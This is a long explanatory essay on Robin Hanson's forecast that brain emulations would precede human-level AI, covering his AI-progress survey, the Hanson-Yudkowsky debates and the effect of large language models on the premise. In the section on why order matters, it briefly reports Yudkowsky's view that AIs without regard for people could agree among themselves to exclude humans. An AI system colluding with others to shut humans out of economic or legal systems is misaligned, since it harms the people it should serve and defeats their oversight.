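# Brain emulation before human-level AI: Hanson's em economy forecast and what deep learning did to it

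## Brain emulation, human-level AI and the em economy

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way to make a machine that can do human work. Engineers would scan a particular human brain in fine detail and use the scan to build and run a computer model that responds to inputs as that brain would. Nobody has done this with a human brain. Since 1994 the economist Robin Hanson, of George Mason University, has argued that it may happen before anyone reaches human-level artificial intelligence by other means. If it does, he thinks ordinary economics is enough to predict much of what would follow, starting with an enormous population of copied workers on very low pay.

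Hanson's 2016 book describes a world run by "ems", his name for working emulations of people. A few years later, AI companies began to sell large language models, which learn to write and reason from huge quantities of text and involve no brain scans. Hanson may therefore have been wrong that ems would arrive before human-level AI. He may still have been right about much of the economics, because a company can copy a language model at least as easily as it could copy an em.

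### Two routes to a machine that can work

Hanson told the science writer John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that an emulation would need cheap computers, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical resolution, and a model of how each kind of brain cell processes signals, and that none of the three was good enough yet. The scan would show a brain's cells, their types and how they connect. The models would describe how each cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out. A computer that used these models to simulate the scanned cells and their connections should behave like the person. If the emulation also had eyes, ears and hands, or a simulated body in virtual reality, an employer could talk to it and hire it.

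Hanson compares this to moving old software onto a new computer. A programmer can write an emulator, which makes the new machine behave like the old one, and then run the old software without knowing how it works. Hanson (1994) wrote in *If Uploads Come First* that the makers of an em would likewise need to understand the brain only at the lowest level. They would have to know how a synapse or a cell behaves, but not why a brain full of them can draft a contract. Much of Hanson's case that emulation would come first rests on this difference. He leaves aside whether an em would feel anything. The economics only requires that an em act as the original person would.

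Hanson argued in a 2011 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that a brain emulation is worth almost nothing until it is accurate enough to work as well as the person it was made from. The debate appears in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Because an emulation project has little to sell before it reaches that point, and few investors tolerate ten years of losses, Hanson expected most such projects to fail within a decade. Other kinds of AI can be useful before they match human ability. Chess programs and translation software found users long before any machine could do a whole human job.

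De novo AI is human-level AI that people build or train by any route other than scanning and copying a brain. In 1994 Hanson mostly had in mind programmers designing intelligence from scratch. By 2015, in a grant proposal that Open Philanthropy published, he was distinguishing a steady accumulation of software tools from a dramatic breakthrough in the design of minds. Large language models fit neither description neatly. They are trained networks, meaning neural networks whose abilities come from adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights to fit data. Engineers choose the network and the training procedure but don't program the skills by hand. Language models do inherit something from people, since much of their data is human writing, but they are still de novo AI because no one scans a brain to make them.

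### A claim about order

The uploads-first premise is the forecast that ems will arrive before de novo AI, whatever the date. ("Upload" was Hanson's word for an em in 1994.) A delay that held up both technologies equally would not affect it. The distinction between order and date came up on a mailing list, where Hanson (2007) took his rough estimate of the time to emulation as an anchor and compared AI with it. Yudkowsky replied that which comes first, regardless of the dates, was a separate question.

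Hanson later bet money that emulations would come before other kinds of human-level AI. He announced the wager, with Joshua Fox, on his blog Overcoming Bias. It will be settled when non-biological minds of human level or above first control more computing power than ordinary biological humans do, counting human brains as computing power. If emulations control more of the non-biological share than other kinds of AI do, Fox pays Hanson whatever $3,000 invested in a stock index fund on the day of the bet has grown to. If other kinds of AI control more, Hanson pays Fox. The bet has no deadline. In mixed cases, the outcome depends on whether the winning AI is closer to an emulation of the cell connections in one particular brain or to the general algorithms typical of AI journals. A large language model is plainly closer to the algorithms.

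It is harder to tell how firmly Hanson believed the premise. In 1994 he called the scenario "rather likely". In the 2011 debate he described emulation as the most likely way for the contents of human heads to end up in silicon. At an MIT seminar on the book, according to MIT IDE, the university's digital-economy centre, he offered it as "a good guess" about the source of the next great economic change. He also told Horgan that a scenario with at least a one percent chance of happening deserves its own book, a threshold the em scenario meets. A one percent forecast is hardly discredited when the event doesn't happen. Hanson's bet with Fox was at even odds, so it is a better guide to what he thought.

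Ems could arrive first and still not matter much if de novo AI followed soon after, so Hanson's forecast depends on a gap between the two. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human level when ems appear, which leaves a long period in which employers want em labour. In the 1994 paper, the upload era ends when human-level AI becomes available at competitive hardware costs, or when engineers learn enough about the brain to redesign it substantially. The gap can be short in calendar time. Hanson expects the whole era to last only a year or two, but he also expects the typical em to run at about a thousand times human speed, so one year on Earth would hold a thousand years of em experience.

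### The em economy

The em economy is the economy Hanson describes, in which ems are cheaper than human workers. His 1994 paper already contains the complete core argument, which is a short chain of cause and effect.

1. An em is software, so anyone with access to the file and to spare hardware can copy it cheaply. Each copy starts with the original's memories and skills and can go to work at once.
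2. Owners, lenders or the ems themselves go on making copies for as long as a copy earns more than its running cost, which is the price of the hardware, power and upkeep that keep it working.
3. The copies compete with one another and with humans for the same jobs, and wages fall towards running cost. That is well below what a human needs to live on.
4. Total output rises fast, because factories can now produce workers as quickly as they produce machines. Hanson puts the doubling time of the world economy at somewhere between a few weeks and a month, against roughly 15 years now.
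5. The ems that fill this economy are copies of the few people who accept such a life, who will work hard for little and do not mind that many of their copies are short-lived. Everyone else leaves fewer copies or none.

Each em is poor in the sense that it earns little more than the cost of running it, but the em world as a whole grows very rich. Humans have to retire, and how they fare depends on what they own. In a talk with the same title as his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson said that humans would start out with all the capital, which would double as often as the economy did. People who own nothing except their ability to work would starve unless they had arranged insurance or some form of sharing beforehand.

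Hanson expects copying to shape em society. All the ems descended from one original person form a copy clan, and he expects about a thousand clans to earn most of the wages. Much of the work goes to spurs, which are copies that an em makes at the start of a working day and that end or retire after a short task. He predicts that ems would come to think of a spur's ending much as people think of a party they were too drunk to remember, because ems who were distressed by it would lose work to ems who were not.

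Hanson's forecast depends on several assumptions, which he states openly. He assumes competitive markets with little regulation because he wants to describe what happens if people do the least to avoid it. A strong enough world authority could restrict copying, but it would need a great deal of surveillance. He also treats ems as black boxes. An owner can switch an em on or off, copy it, erase it, or run it faster or slower, but cannot edit it beyond a limited set of tweaks or combine its talents with another em's. Much of the forecast depends on this last assumption because it keeps ems human. An economy of minds that engineers could freely rewrite would need a separate analysis.

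### From the 1994 paper to large language models

Hanson came to the subject from AI, after nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. He published *If Uploads Come First* in *Extropy*, a small magazine for people who expected technology to transform human life. In this short paper he advises taxing uploads if voters insist, but not banning them, because total wealth will be higher with them and could in principle leave almost everyone better off.

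In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky held a long debate on Overcoming Bias about "foom", the idea that a single AI project might improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought this a serious prospect, while Hanson thought it improbable. On 22 November Hanson turned to brain emulation, the AI scenario he understood best. He described a huge and sudden economic change that no single team would control, because rivals would be close behind and information would leak. He called the emulated minds "bots" in that post, then suggested "ems" in the comments. Yudkowsky agreed to the word but asked what had been wrong with "uploads". They debated live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, published the collected exchanges as an ebook in 2013, according to a LessWrong guide to the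 debate.

*The Age of Em* followed in June 2016, with an enlarged paperback two years later. Hanson assumes that ems are cheap and works through subjects from the cooling of cities to marriage and law, applying each field's standard theory.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months large language models went from a research topic to a mass product. This changed how outsiders rated the premise that brain emulations would arrive before human-level AI. Hanson has a second bet on which will come first, with the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, who posted it on the forecasting site Metaculus as *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*. At one point the 71 forecasters on the question gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning. He discussed the new models in a 2025 interview, Closer To Truth's *Robin Hanson on the Age of AI and Large Language Models*, and presented the book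 again at a Foresight Institute meeting, *The Age of EM* (2026). His fallback position is that the scenario stays relevant even if ems eventually earn only a tenth of world income.

### Why the order matters

An em has the habits, fears and affections of the person whose brain was scanned, and Hanson's whole method depends on this. He can use what economists and psychologists know about people to predict how ems will behave because ems are people, though unusually able and hard-working ones. Yudkowsky agreed on this much in 2008, when he placed emulations in "the modified-human family" rather than the AI family.

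A trained network need not have any of this. Its dispositions come from its training data and whatever its developers reward, and it can write convincingly about being tired or wanting a raise without being tired or wanting one. Its abilities may also be distributed quite differently from a person's. Yudkowsky warned in 2011 that an AI unlike the brain would have no single speed relative to a human, and might do arithmetic immensely faster but basic science a little slower. Each copy of an em is a complete worker, whereas copies of a trained network all have the same uneven abilities, so an employer may still need people for the tasks the network does badly.

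In his talk, Hanson pointed out that several of his conclusions hold for any robot that a computer file can represent. Its owners can copy it, back it up and send it across the world at the speed of light, and its wages fall to the cost of making more of it. But he derives his predictions about clans, loyalty, religion and attitudes to death from what people are like, so those do depend on human minds.

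Whether ems or human-level AI arrive first also matters for safety, though ems would not necessarily behave well just because their minds are human. Yudkowsky listed among the drawbacks of ems that they might resent being exploited, and that people who seemed nice at first might slowly go insane. He also thought it unrealistic that a vast population of faster, smarter ems would let humans live off them for more than a week. Hanson replied that ems would need property rights and courts to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to wreck those institutions by robbing the humans who shared them. He thought the same reasoning applied to AIs. Yudkowsky disagreed, because he thought AIs with no inborn regard for people could easily agree among themselves to exclude humans from the system.

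## Hanson's case that emulation would come first

Hanson argued that brain emulation would come before human-level AI written by programmers. He thought programmers would need centuries to work out how intelligence is organised and then write it. Making an em requires scanning a brain and learning how its smallest parts behave, which he thought engineers would probably manage within about a century.

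### Porting a brain

Hanson compares brain emulation to porting software, which means moving it to a new computer without rewriting it from scratch. If a firm wants its old accounting package on a new machine, programmers can study what the package does and write a replacement, which requires understanding accounting. They can instead translate the old code into a language the new machine runs, which requires knowing only the two languages. Hanson argued in 1994 that AI researchers were trying to write the replacement, whereas uploading would be a translation.

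In this comparison, the "language" of a brain is the behaviour of its small parts. Hanson left open whether these would be synapses, cells or clusters of cells. His argument required each part to have limited internal states and limited ways of affecting its neighbours, so that modellers could describe how its state changes when signals arrive. If the model of each part was good enough, the emulation could get many details wrong and still behave like the person.

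Hanson had two reasons for thinking that good enough models exist. Ordinary physics and chemistry are finite and local, so a part of the brain responds only to what is near it. Brain states are also stable against small disturbances. A person with a slight fever keeps the same memories and skills, and a model with slight errors should keep them too. Hanson thought it extremely unlikely that the physicist Roger Penrose was right to look for non-local quantum effects in the brain. He conceded that a good enough model might be hard to find. His two reasons support the claim that success is possible in principle, but they give no estimate of how long it would take.

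In 2011 the technology writer Timothy Lee criticized the comparison with software, in a passage Hanson quotes in *Signal Mappers Decouple* on Overcoming Bias. Lee argued that one computer can emulate another only because people designed them. Every digital computer has a specification that defines what an emulator must reproduce and what it can ignore. The brain has no specification, and nobody has nearly enough hardware to simulate all of its physics instead.

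Hanson answered that a modeller needs to know only the few physical quantities that carry the brain's signals and how each part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Lee's *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* quotes Hanson's evidence for this, that 200,000 people already had artificial ears. Those devices work without simulating the physics of an ear the way forecasters simulate the weather.

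Artificial ears show that a replacement can leave out most of the biology. But their makers knew what an ear has to deliver and could ask patients whether they heard it. They also didn't need to read out anything a particular ear had learned. An em is valuable because of what a particular brain has learned, which is stored in the states of its parts. Engineers would have to know which of those states matter before they could tell whether a scan had captured enough, so Lee's objection still applies.

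### Hardware before software

Porting might be easier than design and still take longer to arrive. To conclude that emulation would come first, Hanson also needed design to be very slow, and in his 1994 paper he mostly assumed this. Under the heading "If A.I. Is Hard", he points out that the brain is among the most complex systems known and suggests that designing something equally capable might be one of the hardest tasks people ever take on. In a footnote he says this is his impression from his time in AI research, and that many AI researchers disagree.

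If Hanson was right, computers would become as powerful as brains well before anyone could program them to be as intelligent. Hardware gets cheaper whether or not anyone understands minds, but programmers take a long time to learn to use it well. In 1994 they could do far more with a thirty-year-old computer than its first owners could. Hanson suspected that the computers of 1994 could run a slow AI contract lawyer if anyone knew how to write one. For illustration, he assumed that a brain model running at normal speed would need 10^15 instructions per second and 10^15 bits of fast memory.

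Emulation could come first during the years when people have the hardware for human-level AI but not the software. By then, computers may beat people at many particular tasks, but firms would still produce much less if they cut their human workers. An em can do what those workers do, so investors would have good reason to pay for the first one. Hanson's assumption that AI is hard therefore explains both why there would be time to develop emulation and why people would fund it. This makes the case more fragile than it looks. If AI took over a large share of human work without reaching human level, ems would earn less when they arrived, and fewer people would pay to develop them.

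### Three technologies and one century

Hanson told Horgan that the computers, scans and cell models would probably all be ready "within roughly a century". Modellers need only one model for each kind of cell, so the task is far smaller than the number of cells suggests. The scans need chemical as well as spatial resolution, because a cell's shape and connections alone may not be enough to predict how it will behave. When Horgan objected that scientists can't explain brains, Hanson replied that explanation comes in degrees. Scientists partly understand muscle, bone, blood and skin, and engineers have already built working replacements for some of the organs that exchange signals with the brain.

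Sandberg and Bostrom also treated emulation as a development project, and their *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) set out a roadmap for it. They wrote it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Hanson was later a research associate.

His other reason for expecting something big within a century comes from economic history. In his talk on the book, Hanson said that the economy of human foragers doubled about every 250,000 years, that of farmers about every thousand, and that the industrial economy doubles about every fifteen. Each transition took less time than the economy had previously needed to double. If the pattern continues, the next transition will come in the next century or so, take ten years or less, and leave an economy that doubles about once a month. Farming shortened the doubling time by a factor of 250 and industry by a factor of about 67. Dividing fifteen years by those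 factors gives a doubling time between about three weeks and three months.

This trend is drawn from two transitions, and even if it holds, it doesn't show which technology will cause the third. Hanson settled on ems by elimination. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he argued that it is hard to imagine any other disruption as large as AI, and that ems seem likely to be ready sooner than the usual kind of AI.

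The premise depends on how fast two fields are moving, and Hanson measured their speeds differently. For AI, he asked people in the field how much progress they had made, and extrapolated. For scanning and cell modelling, he judged what engineers ought to be able to do. But much of that work is still research, and in his own 1994 account, a model that is nearly good enough but gets something like the hormonal control of emotion wrong would probably go mad or attempt suicide. The work is also expensive. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, of $7–21 billion just for people to check the tracing in a map of one mouse brain. A century may still be enough, since the expert timelines reported in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* start in the mid-2040s at the earliest, but those timelines generally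 refer to simulating a brain for a few seconds.

### Asking researchers how far they had come

Hanson's evidence that AI would take centuries came from an informal survey. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he described a 2012 visit to a conference on probability in AI, a subject he had worked on before leaving AI research in 1993. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges rated 27 percent of its sentences true and found that 8 percent described something important in the video. Hanson knew how hard the problem was and called this "actually pretty impressive".

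He then estimated that in twenty years the field had come 5 to 10 percent of the way from where it had started to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others at the conference with twenty years in the field roughly agreed. Over the next five years he asked researchers he met at talks and workshops for the same estimate, and added their answers to the post. He asked about each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier because, in hindsight, anyone can define an area in which progress has been excellent.

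| Year | Researcher | Field | Share of the distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Robin Hanson | Probability in AI | 5–10% | None |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not given |
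| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level before the period began | Not given |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early stages of human vision | 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | Not given |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster, in the last 2–3 years |
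| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster, in the last 5 years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster, in the last 5 years |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations that humans can understand | Under 0.5% | Not given |

Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave no figure of his own but agreed with Cardie and Faltings. He said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years. That makes fourteen named people besides Hanson. Nine of the fourteen answers in the table fall between 5 and 10 percent.

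At a constant pace, a field that covers 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human level in twenty years needs 200 to 400 years to cover all of it, which gives Hanson's "two to four centuries" for a typical subfield. In *The Age of Em* he added that a broadly capable AI would probably need even longer, because it must reach human level in most subfields, not just half. The same rates explain his assumption that other AI will be less than halfway to human level when ems appear, since a field would cover only 25 to 50 percent of the distance in a century.

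AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, checked the result against a larger sample. Its *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) gives a median of 372 years from 2020 for Hanson's respondents. In 2016 the group had asked machine-learning researchers much the same question, and the median of their 107 usable answers was 36 years.

Part of the gap comes from Hanson's rule of asking only people with at least twenty years in a field. Only eight people in the 2016 survey had that much experience, and their median estimate was 142 years, compared with 24 for the 69 people with less than ten years' experience. Hanson's sample also included areas, such as analogical reasoning, that nobody in the larger survey named. His rule makes some sense, because people who have only seen a boom tend to extrapolate it. But if most of the progress is recent,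 veterans who average over their whole careers will understate the current pace. We can't tell which bias is larger from the fifteen or so people Hanson happened to meet.

### Would the pace stay the same?

The answers in the last column of the table changed over the years. In 2012 nobody reported any acceleration. The four people who did report it all answered in 2014 or later, and three of them said it had begun within the previous five years.

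Acceleration can make this extrapolation greatly overestimate the time remaining. Suppose a field's ability doubles every five years. Twenty years before it reaches human level, it will be one sixteenth of the way, and a veteran will correctly report that it has covered about 6 percent of the distance in the past twenty years, a typical answer in Hanson's survey. Dividing twenty years by 6 percent gives more than three centuries, but the field has only twenty years to go. The veteran would also report strong acceleration, so Hanson was right to ask about it. He should have given more weight to the answers he got after 2014.

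He defended the method in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. AI researchers asked directly when human-level AI will arrive usually say 40 or 50 years. Hanson distrusted this because the answer changes with the wording. When the question is when most people will lose their jobs, researchers give dates about twice as far away, although computers that could do everything more cheaply would presumably take those jobs. His explanation was that people thinking about something distant and abstract trust simple theories and forget the obstacles, whereas someone who has spent twenty years on one problem remembers every obstacle still in the way. The 2016 survey only partly supports this explanation. Some of its other ways of asking for a date produced inconsistent answers, as Hanson would expect. But when AI Impacts asked directly for the year with an even chance of human-level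 AI, the median was 36 years from 2020, the same as the extrapolation from fractional progress.

Hanson also expected steady progress because he thought innovation usually comes in many small steps. Lumpy innovation, which comes in a few large jumps, is less common. If human-level AI arrived in one jump, at a random moment with an average wait of 200 years, its chance of arriving would be half a percent every year, starting now. If it instead needed thousands of small steps, it would arrive close to the 200-year mark, with a negligible chance of arriving next year.

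Hanson drew his evidence for small steps from inside and outside AI. In every academic field, the most cited papers receive only a small share of all citations. The performance of the best locomotives has risen fairly smoothly since about 1800. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, looked to him like a jump, but no larger than others in the previous seventy years of computing. He had also seen earlier booms in which people concluded from amazing demonstrations that human-level AI was close.

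The locomotive data are good evidence about progress in locomotives. Citations are a weaker guide to progress because they measure how academics assign credit, and a method that thousands of later papers take for granted may add far more to what machines can do than its citations suggest. Hanson told AI Impacts that past experience is relevant if researchers are still in "a similar regime", with the same kinds of problems, tools, people and incentives.

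### Designing a mind and training one

The largest weakness in the case is its view of AI. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson described the usual route to AI as hand-coded algorithms, "including statistics". He thought brains are smart mainly because they contain many tools, each useful for a fairly wide range of tasks but none fully general. If that is how intelligence works, and people have to write the tools one at a time, then the rate of progress in each subfield is a good guide to the rate of progress in AI as a whole.

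Training a neural network is different work, because it produces an internal organisation that nobody wrote and that the network's makers only partly understand. A better training method can improve speech, vision and translation together, so the rates of progress Hanson collected from separate subfields may all change at once.

Training also removes the advantage that Hanson claimed for porting. He expected emulation to come first because its engineers would not need to understand how a mind is organised, but engineers who train networks do not need to understand that either. His hardware argument then favours training. If computers reach the power of a brain before anyone can write a mind, people who train networks can use them immediately, while people who want to make ems must still wait for scans and cell models.

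Emulation still has the advantage that an accurate em would have all the abilities of the person it copies. Training a network does not guarantee that range, and in 2012 or 2016 a sceptic could reasonably doubt that training would ever cover everything people do at work. Emulation is therefore a more certain route to human-level machines if its engineers ever finish, but that is no reason to expect them to finish first.

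### The odds in *The Age of Em*

In the book, Hanson expected his analysis to be a useful guide to at least 30 percent of possible futures if his key assumptions hold, and to at least 5 percent without that condition. He repeats these figures in a later Overcoming Bias post, *Why Age of Em Will Happen*. The blog Slate Star Codex, which reviewed the book in 2016, quotes the unconditional figure as 10 percent, but the preface to the 2018 paperback also gives 5 percent.

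In that preface, posted on Overcoming Bias as *Age of Em Paperback*, Hanson explains that the 5 percent is the chance both that something like brain emulation will be the first human-level machine intelligence and that his account of what follows will be mostly right. According to Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson's book puts the chance of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand.

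Both figures are minimums, so they don't show how likely he thought it was that uploads would come first. If they were exact, they would imply at most a one in six chance that all his key assumptions were true. Those assumptions include much more than the order of arrival, so this is compatible with his even-odds bet against Fox, which depended only on the order. He later raised the unconditional figure to 80 percent, under a looser definition of success.

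## The early case that AI would come first, or soon after

Years before *The Age of Em*, Yudkowsky argued that programmers would build human-level AI before anyone could emulate a brain. Neither he nor Hanson was very sure of the order at the time. When their 2008 debate opened, Hanson wrote that they seemed to disagree "modestly" about which approach would succeed first. They agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, even though progress so far did not strongly suggest it would appear in the next few decades. They disagreed most about the chance of foom, in which a single AI suddenly outstrips everyone else. Hanson put it below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

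In 2008, Hanson thought reasonable trend projections put emulation two to six decades away, or between 2028 and 2068. He gave no such range for AI, but took at face value the slow progress so far and the view of most older researchers that success was many decades off. "I guess emulation will come first," he concluded. He was right to call this a guess, since "many decades" could easily fall inside his range for emulation.

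Yudkowsky gave no dates. In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that he had once forecast AI from Moore's law, the steady fall in the price of computing power, but had given it up. The hardware a mind needs depends on how well it is designed, so knowing when computers will match the brain doesn't help much in predicting when AI will arrive. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective on the debate's predictions, quotes his summary of the timing: "I don't know which decade and you don't know either".

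The retrospective counts AI's progress since then as only a small point in Yudkowsky's favour, because both men had spread their forecasts so widely. Suppose, for example, that Hanson gave AI a 40 percent chance of coming first and Yudkowsky gave it 60 percent. If AI does come first, Yudkowsky will have given that outcome only one and a half times the probability Hanson did. But Hanson later made a much firmer claim. Defending the premise of his book, he wrote that ems would come before AI of the usual kind even if ems took many centuries. Evidence that AI will come first counts far more heavily against that claim.

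### Cars, planes and birds

Yudkowsky expected AI to come first mainly because of historical precedent. On the mailing list in 2007 he asked whether anyone had ever first reproduced a useful biological effect by copying low-level biology without understanding how it produced the effect. He couldn't think of a case. Cars don't emulate the biochemistry of horses, and sonar doesn't emulate that of bats. Each time, people came to understand an ability that had seemed mysterious, and engineers then worked backwards from the result they wanted. He argued that in 1880 nobody could have said when powered flight would arrive, but a careful person might have guessed that the first flying machine would not copy a bird's tendons, muscles and wingbeats. He thought people considered emulation the likelier route mainly because it was easy to picture, and that this only reflected how little they understood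 about intelligence.

Hanson admitted he knew of no important biological cases either, and that the lack of them "should give us pause". Besides ported software, he pointed to recorded music and films, and to engineers and organisations that copy designs and procedures they don't fully understand. He also thought Yudkowsky's examples were of the wrong kind, because a horse is useful for its pull, while a brain is useful for how it turns complicated inputs into complicated outputs. He doubted anyone had ever before wanted to reproduce that ability from a living thing.

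The objection that Lee later made about software also applies to the comparison with recorded music. An engineer can record a symphony without knowing any harmony because she knows she only needs to capture the changing air pressure at the microphone, but nobody yet knows what would need to be captured from a brain.

Scott Alexander revived the historical argument when he reviewed the book on his blog, Slate Star Codex. In *Book Review*, Alexander (2016) pointed out that engineers built cars from the physics of combustion, not from the proteins in muscle, and that the Wright brothers' first plane didn't flap its wings. He called this "a very Hansonian counterargument", presumably because Hanson likes to judge a new case by the record of similar ones. Alexander also complained that Hanson held AI forecasts to a stricter standard than emulation forecasts, since as far as Alexander could tell,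 Hanson had not asked any neuroscientists when brain scanning and simulation would be ready.

AI researchers were divided about emulation. In a survey, Bostrom and Müller asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence and let respondents pick several. Among respondents who attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, 46 percent picked whole brain emulation, but none of the respondents from the hundred most cited AI authors did.

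In the historical pattern Yudkowsky described, engineers understand an ability before they build it, and they don't copy the biological detail. Large language models were built without copying that detail, but also without first understanding the abilities they have. He was right to doubt that low-level copying would come first, but he had expected people to reach AI first by understanding intelligence.

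### Insights or contents

In their 2011 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about what makes a brain powerful. Yudkowsky thought its design must be fairly simple because, by his account, the human genome has about thirty thousand genes for the whole body, and most of its 750 megabytes is almost certainly junk. After going through an encyclopedia of cognitive science and a textbook on probabilistic reasoning, he guessed that AI needed "about ten more insights" as large as Judea Pearl's account of causality. He conceded that this was more a sense than a claim he could support with many experiments. But if ten insights were enough, a good team might find them long before anyone could scan a brain.

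Hanson thought a brain is powerful because of how much it contains. He compared it with New York, which thrives because so many people are already there doing specific things. A better-planned city in the desert would attract few of them. Similarly, he thought an AI that began with almost no knowledge would stay far behind humans unless it could inherit what is in their heads, and that emulation was the most likely way to do that. Yudkowsky instead imagined an AI that would absorb that knowledge from the internet.

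Both were partly right. Hanson's premise that a capable machine would have to inherit what people know has held up fairly well, but language models got that knowledge from written text, without any brain scanning.

### The spillover argument

Even if people put all their effort into emulation, their work might produce AI first. Nick Bostrom, who wrote the 2008 roadmap with Sandberg, made this argument in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*. He thought that a crude and distorted version of a human mind would probably come before a faithful one, and that even before then the work would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI", which borrows some principles from the brain without reproducing it realistically.

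Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, argued that progress in hardware, brain imaging or computational neuroscience brings emulation closer but also speeds up brain-like AI. She thought the world would probably be safer if emulation came first and asked whether people could make that happen. Funding neuroscience was the natural step, because hardware is hard to influence and she thought neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck. But that would also help brain-like AI, and she didn't know which it would help more. Bostrom raised the same worry in his book *Superintelligence*. According to a reading group's summary, *Superintelligence 27*, he thought trying to build emulations might produce neuromorphic AI instead, and that this would probably be bad.

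Partial knowledge of the brain helps brain-inspired AI much more than it helps emulation. Hanson had said that a nearly accurate em is worth almost nothing, and Yudkowsky compared this to dialling a phone number, where getting 90 percent of the digits right doesn't get you 90 percent of the person. A designer of brain-inspired AI, by contrast, can use one good principle as soon as somebody finds it.

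Hanson answered that looking inside a brain would teach AI designers little. He compared it to learning to program by reading other people's tangled machine code, which is very hard, and doubted that studying brain circuits would make AI progress even twice as fast. He was describing a world that already had ems, where researchers could examine every circuit and experiment with variations. If studying brains would help so little even then, researchers with only a few partial scans should learn less still. Salamon agreed that the brain looks like "spaghetti code", but thought people could improve it without understanding it, by trying many variations and copying any that worked.

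Hanson's reply is strong against the idea that researchers could read a whole design for intelligence out of a brain. It is weaker against Bostrom, whose neuromorphic AI needs only a few general principles from the brain. Bostrom listed some that were already known: the brain is a neural network, it learns by reinforcement, and it processes perception in a hierarchy. Today's AI developers use neural networks and reinforcement learning, and they didn't need an emulation project for either. Bostrom was right that AI borrowing roughly from the brain could come before a faithful copy, but it required much less new neuroscience than the spillover argument implied.

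Yudkowsky raised a related objection in 2008. Hanson expected the first emulation teams to cut their running costs by several orders of magnitude by simplifying the model step by step and checking each time that the em stayed sane. Yudkowsky doubted that people could do this without understanding how the em's mind worked. He argued that anyone who could make an emulated bird vastly more efficient would have to know a good deal about flight, and anyone who could do the same for an emulated mind could also upgrade it. Hanson replied that the first emulations would probably include far more detail than they needed, so the early savings would come from leaving things out. That is plausible, but researchers would also learn from every successful cut something that thinking can do without, and AI designers could use that knowledge.

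### AI a few hours after ems

Readers who thought *The Age of Em* wasn't weird enough most often objected to Hanson that AI would appear a few hours after the first ems, making the em era too short to matter. Shulman had raised this problem in a 2008 comment on one of Hanson's posts. He asked Hanson to imagine studying for a hundred years in eight hours of ordinary time and then splitting into a million copies, each thinking a thousand times faster than a human. He asked whether such a group could really fail to build a superhuman AI within a month. Hanson replied at the time only that the post assumed emulation without other kinds of machine intelligence, and that other scenarios needed their own posts. Salamon argued more generally that emulation is "not a stable state", because if human researchers can design AI, emulated ones can design it faster.

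Hanson later answered by measuring the remaining distance to AI in economic doublings instead of years. The economy grows mainly through innovation, so he treated a doubling of world output as a fixed amount of progress across all fields, including AI. His survey had suggested that a typical AI subfield would take two to four centuries to reach human level. Three centuries at one doubling every fifteen years is twenty doublings, so ten would remain if ems arrived halfway through.

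If the em economy doubles every month, those ten doublings take ten months. But Hanson expects typical ems to run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into one doubling, so that the skills they learn when young stay useful until they retire. The ems would therefore experience at least ten centuries over the ten doublings, long enough for a great deal of cultural change. At a thousand times human speed, an em would experience about 83 years per month, so a full century would require about 1,200 times human speed.

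He also considered effects that would change the number of doublings. If studying ems doubled the pace of AI research relative to other innovation, five doublings, or five em centuries, would remain. But he expected hardware to improve more slowly in the coming decades, and he thought that much em growth would come from making more ems, without new ideas. If half the growth came that way, the economy would double twice for each step of innovation, and the ten steps would take twenty doublings.

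The more serious challenge is that ems could concentrate on AI research. In a typical version of the argument, as Hanson set it out, a million ems, each a hundred times as good as an average AI researcher, run at a million times human speed. They would supply a hundred billion times as much research effort as the thousand researchers of the past, and so do three centuries of work in a tenth of a second.

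Hanson objected that an em that runs a million times faster costs at least a million times as much, so this team would cost as much as a trillion ems at human speed. An economy with the equivalent of ten billion workers that devoted 1 percent of its labour to AI would have to grow ten-thousandfold, or double about thirteen times, before it could afford the team. He added that people who have published a hundred times as much as their colleagues would not reliably do so again if copied into other research areas. He also wrote that adding researchers brings diminishing returns, and that where people have measured the effect, progress rises roughly with the square root of the number of researchers.

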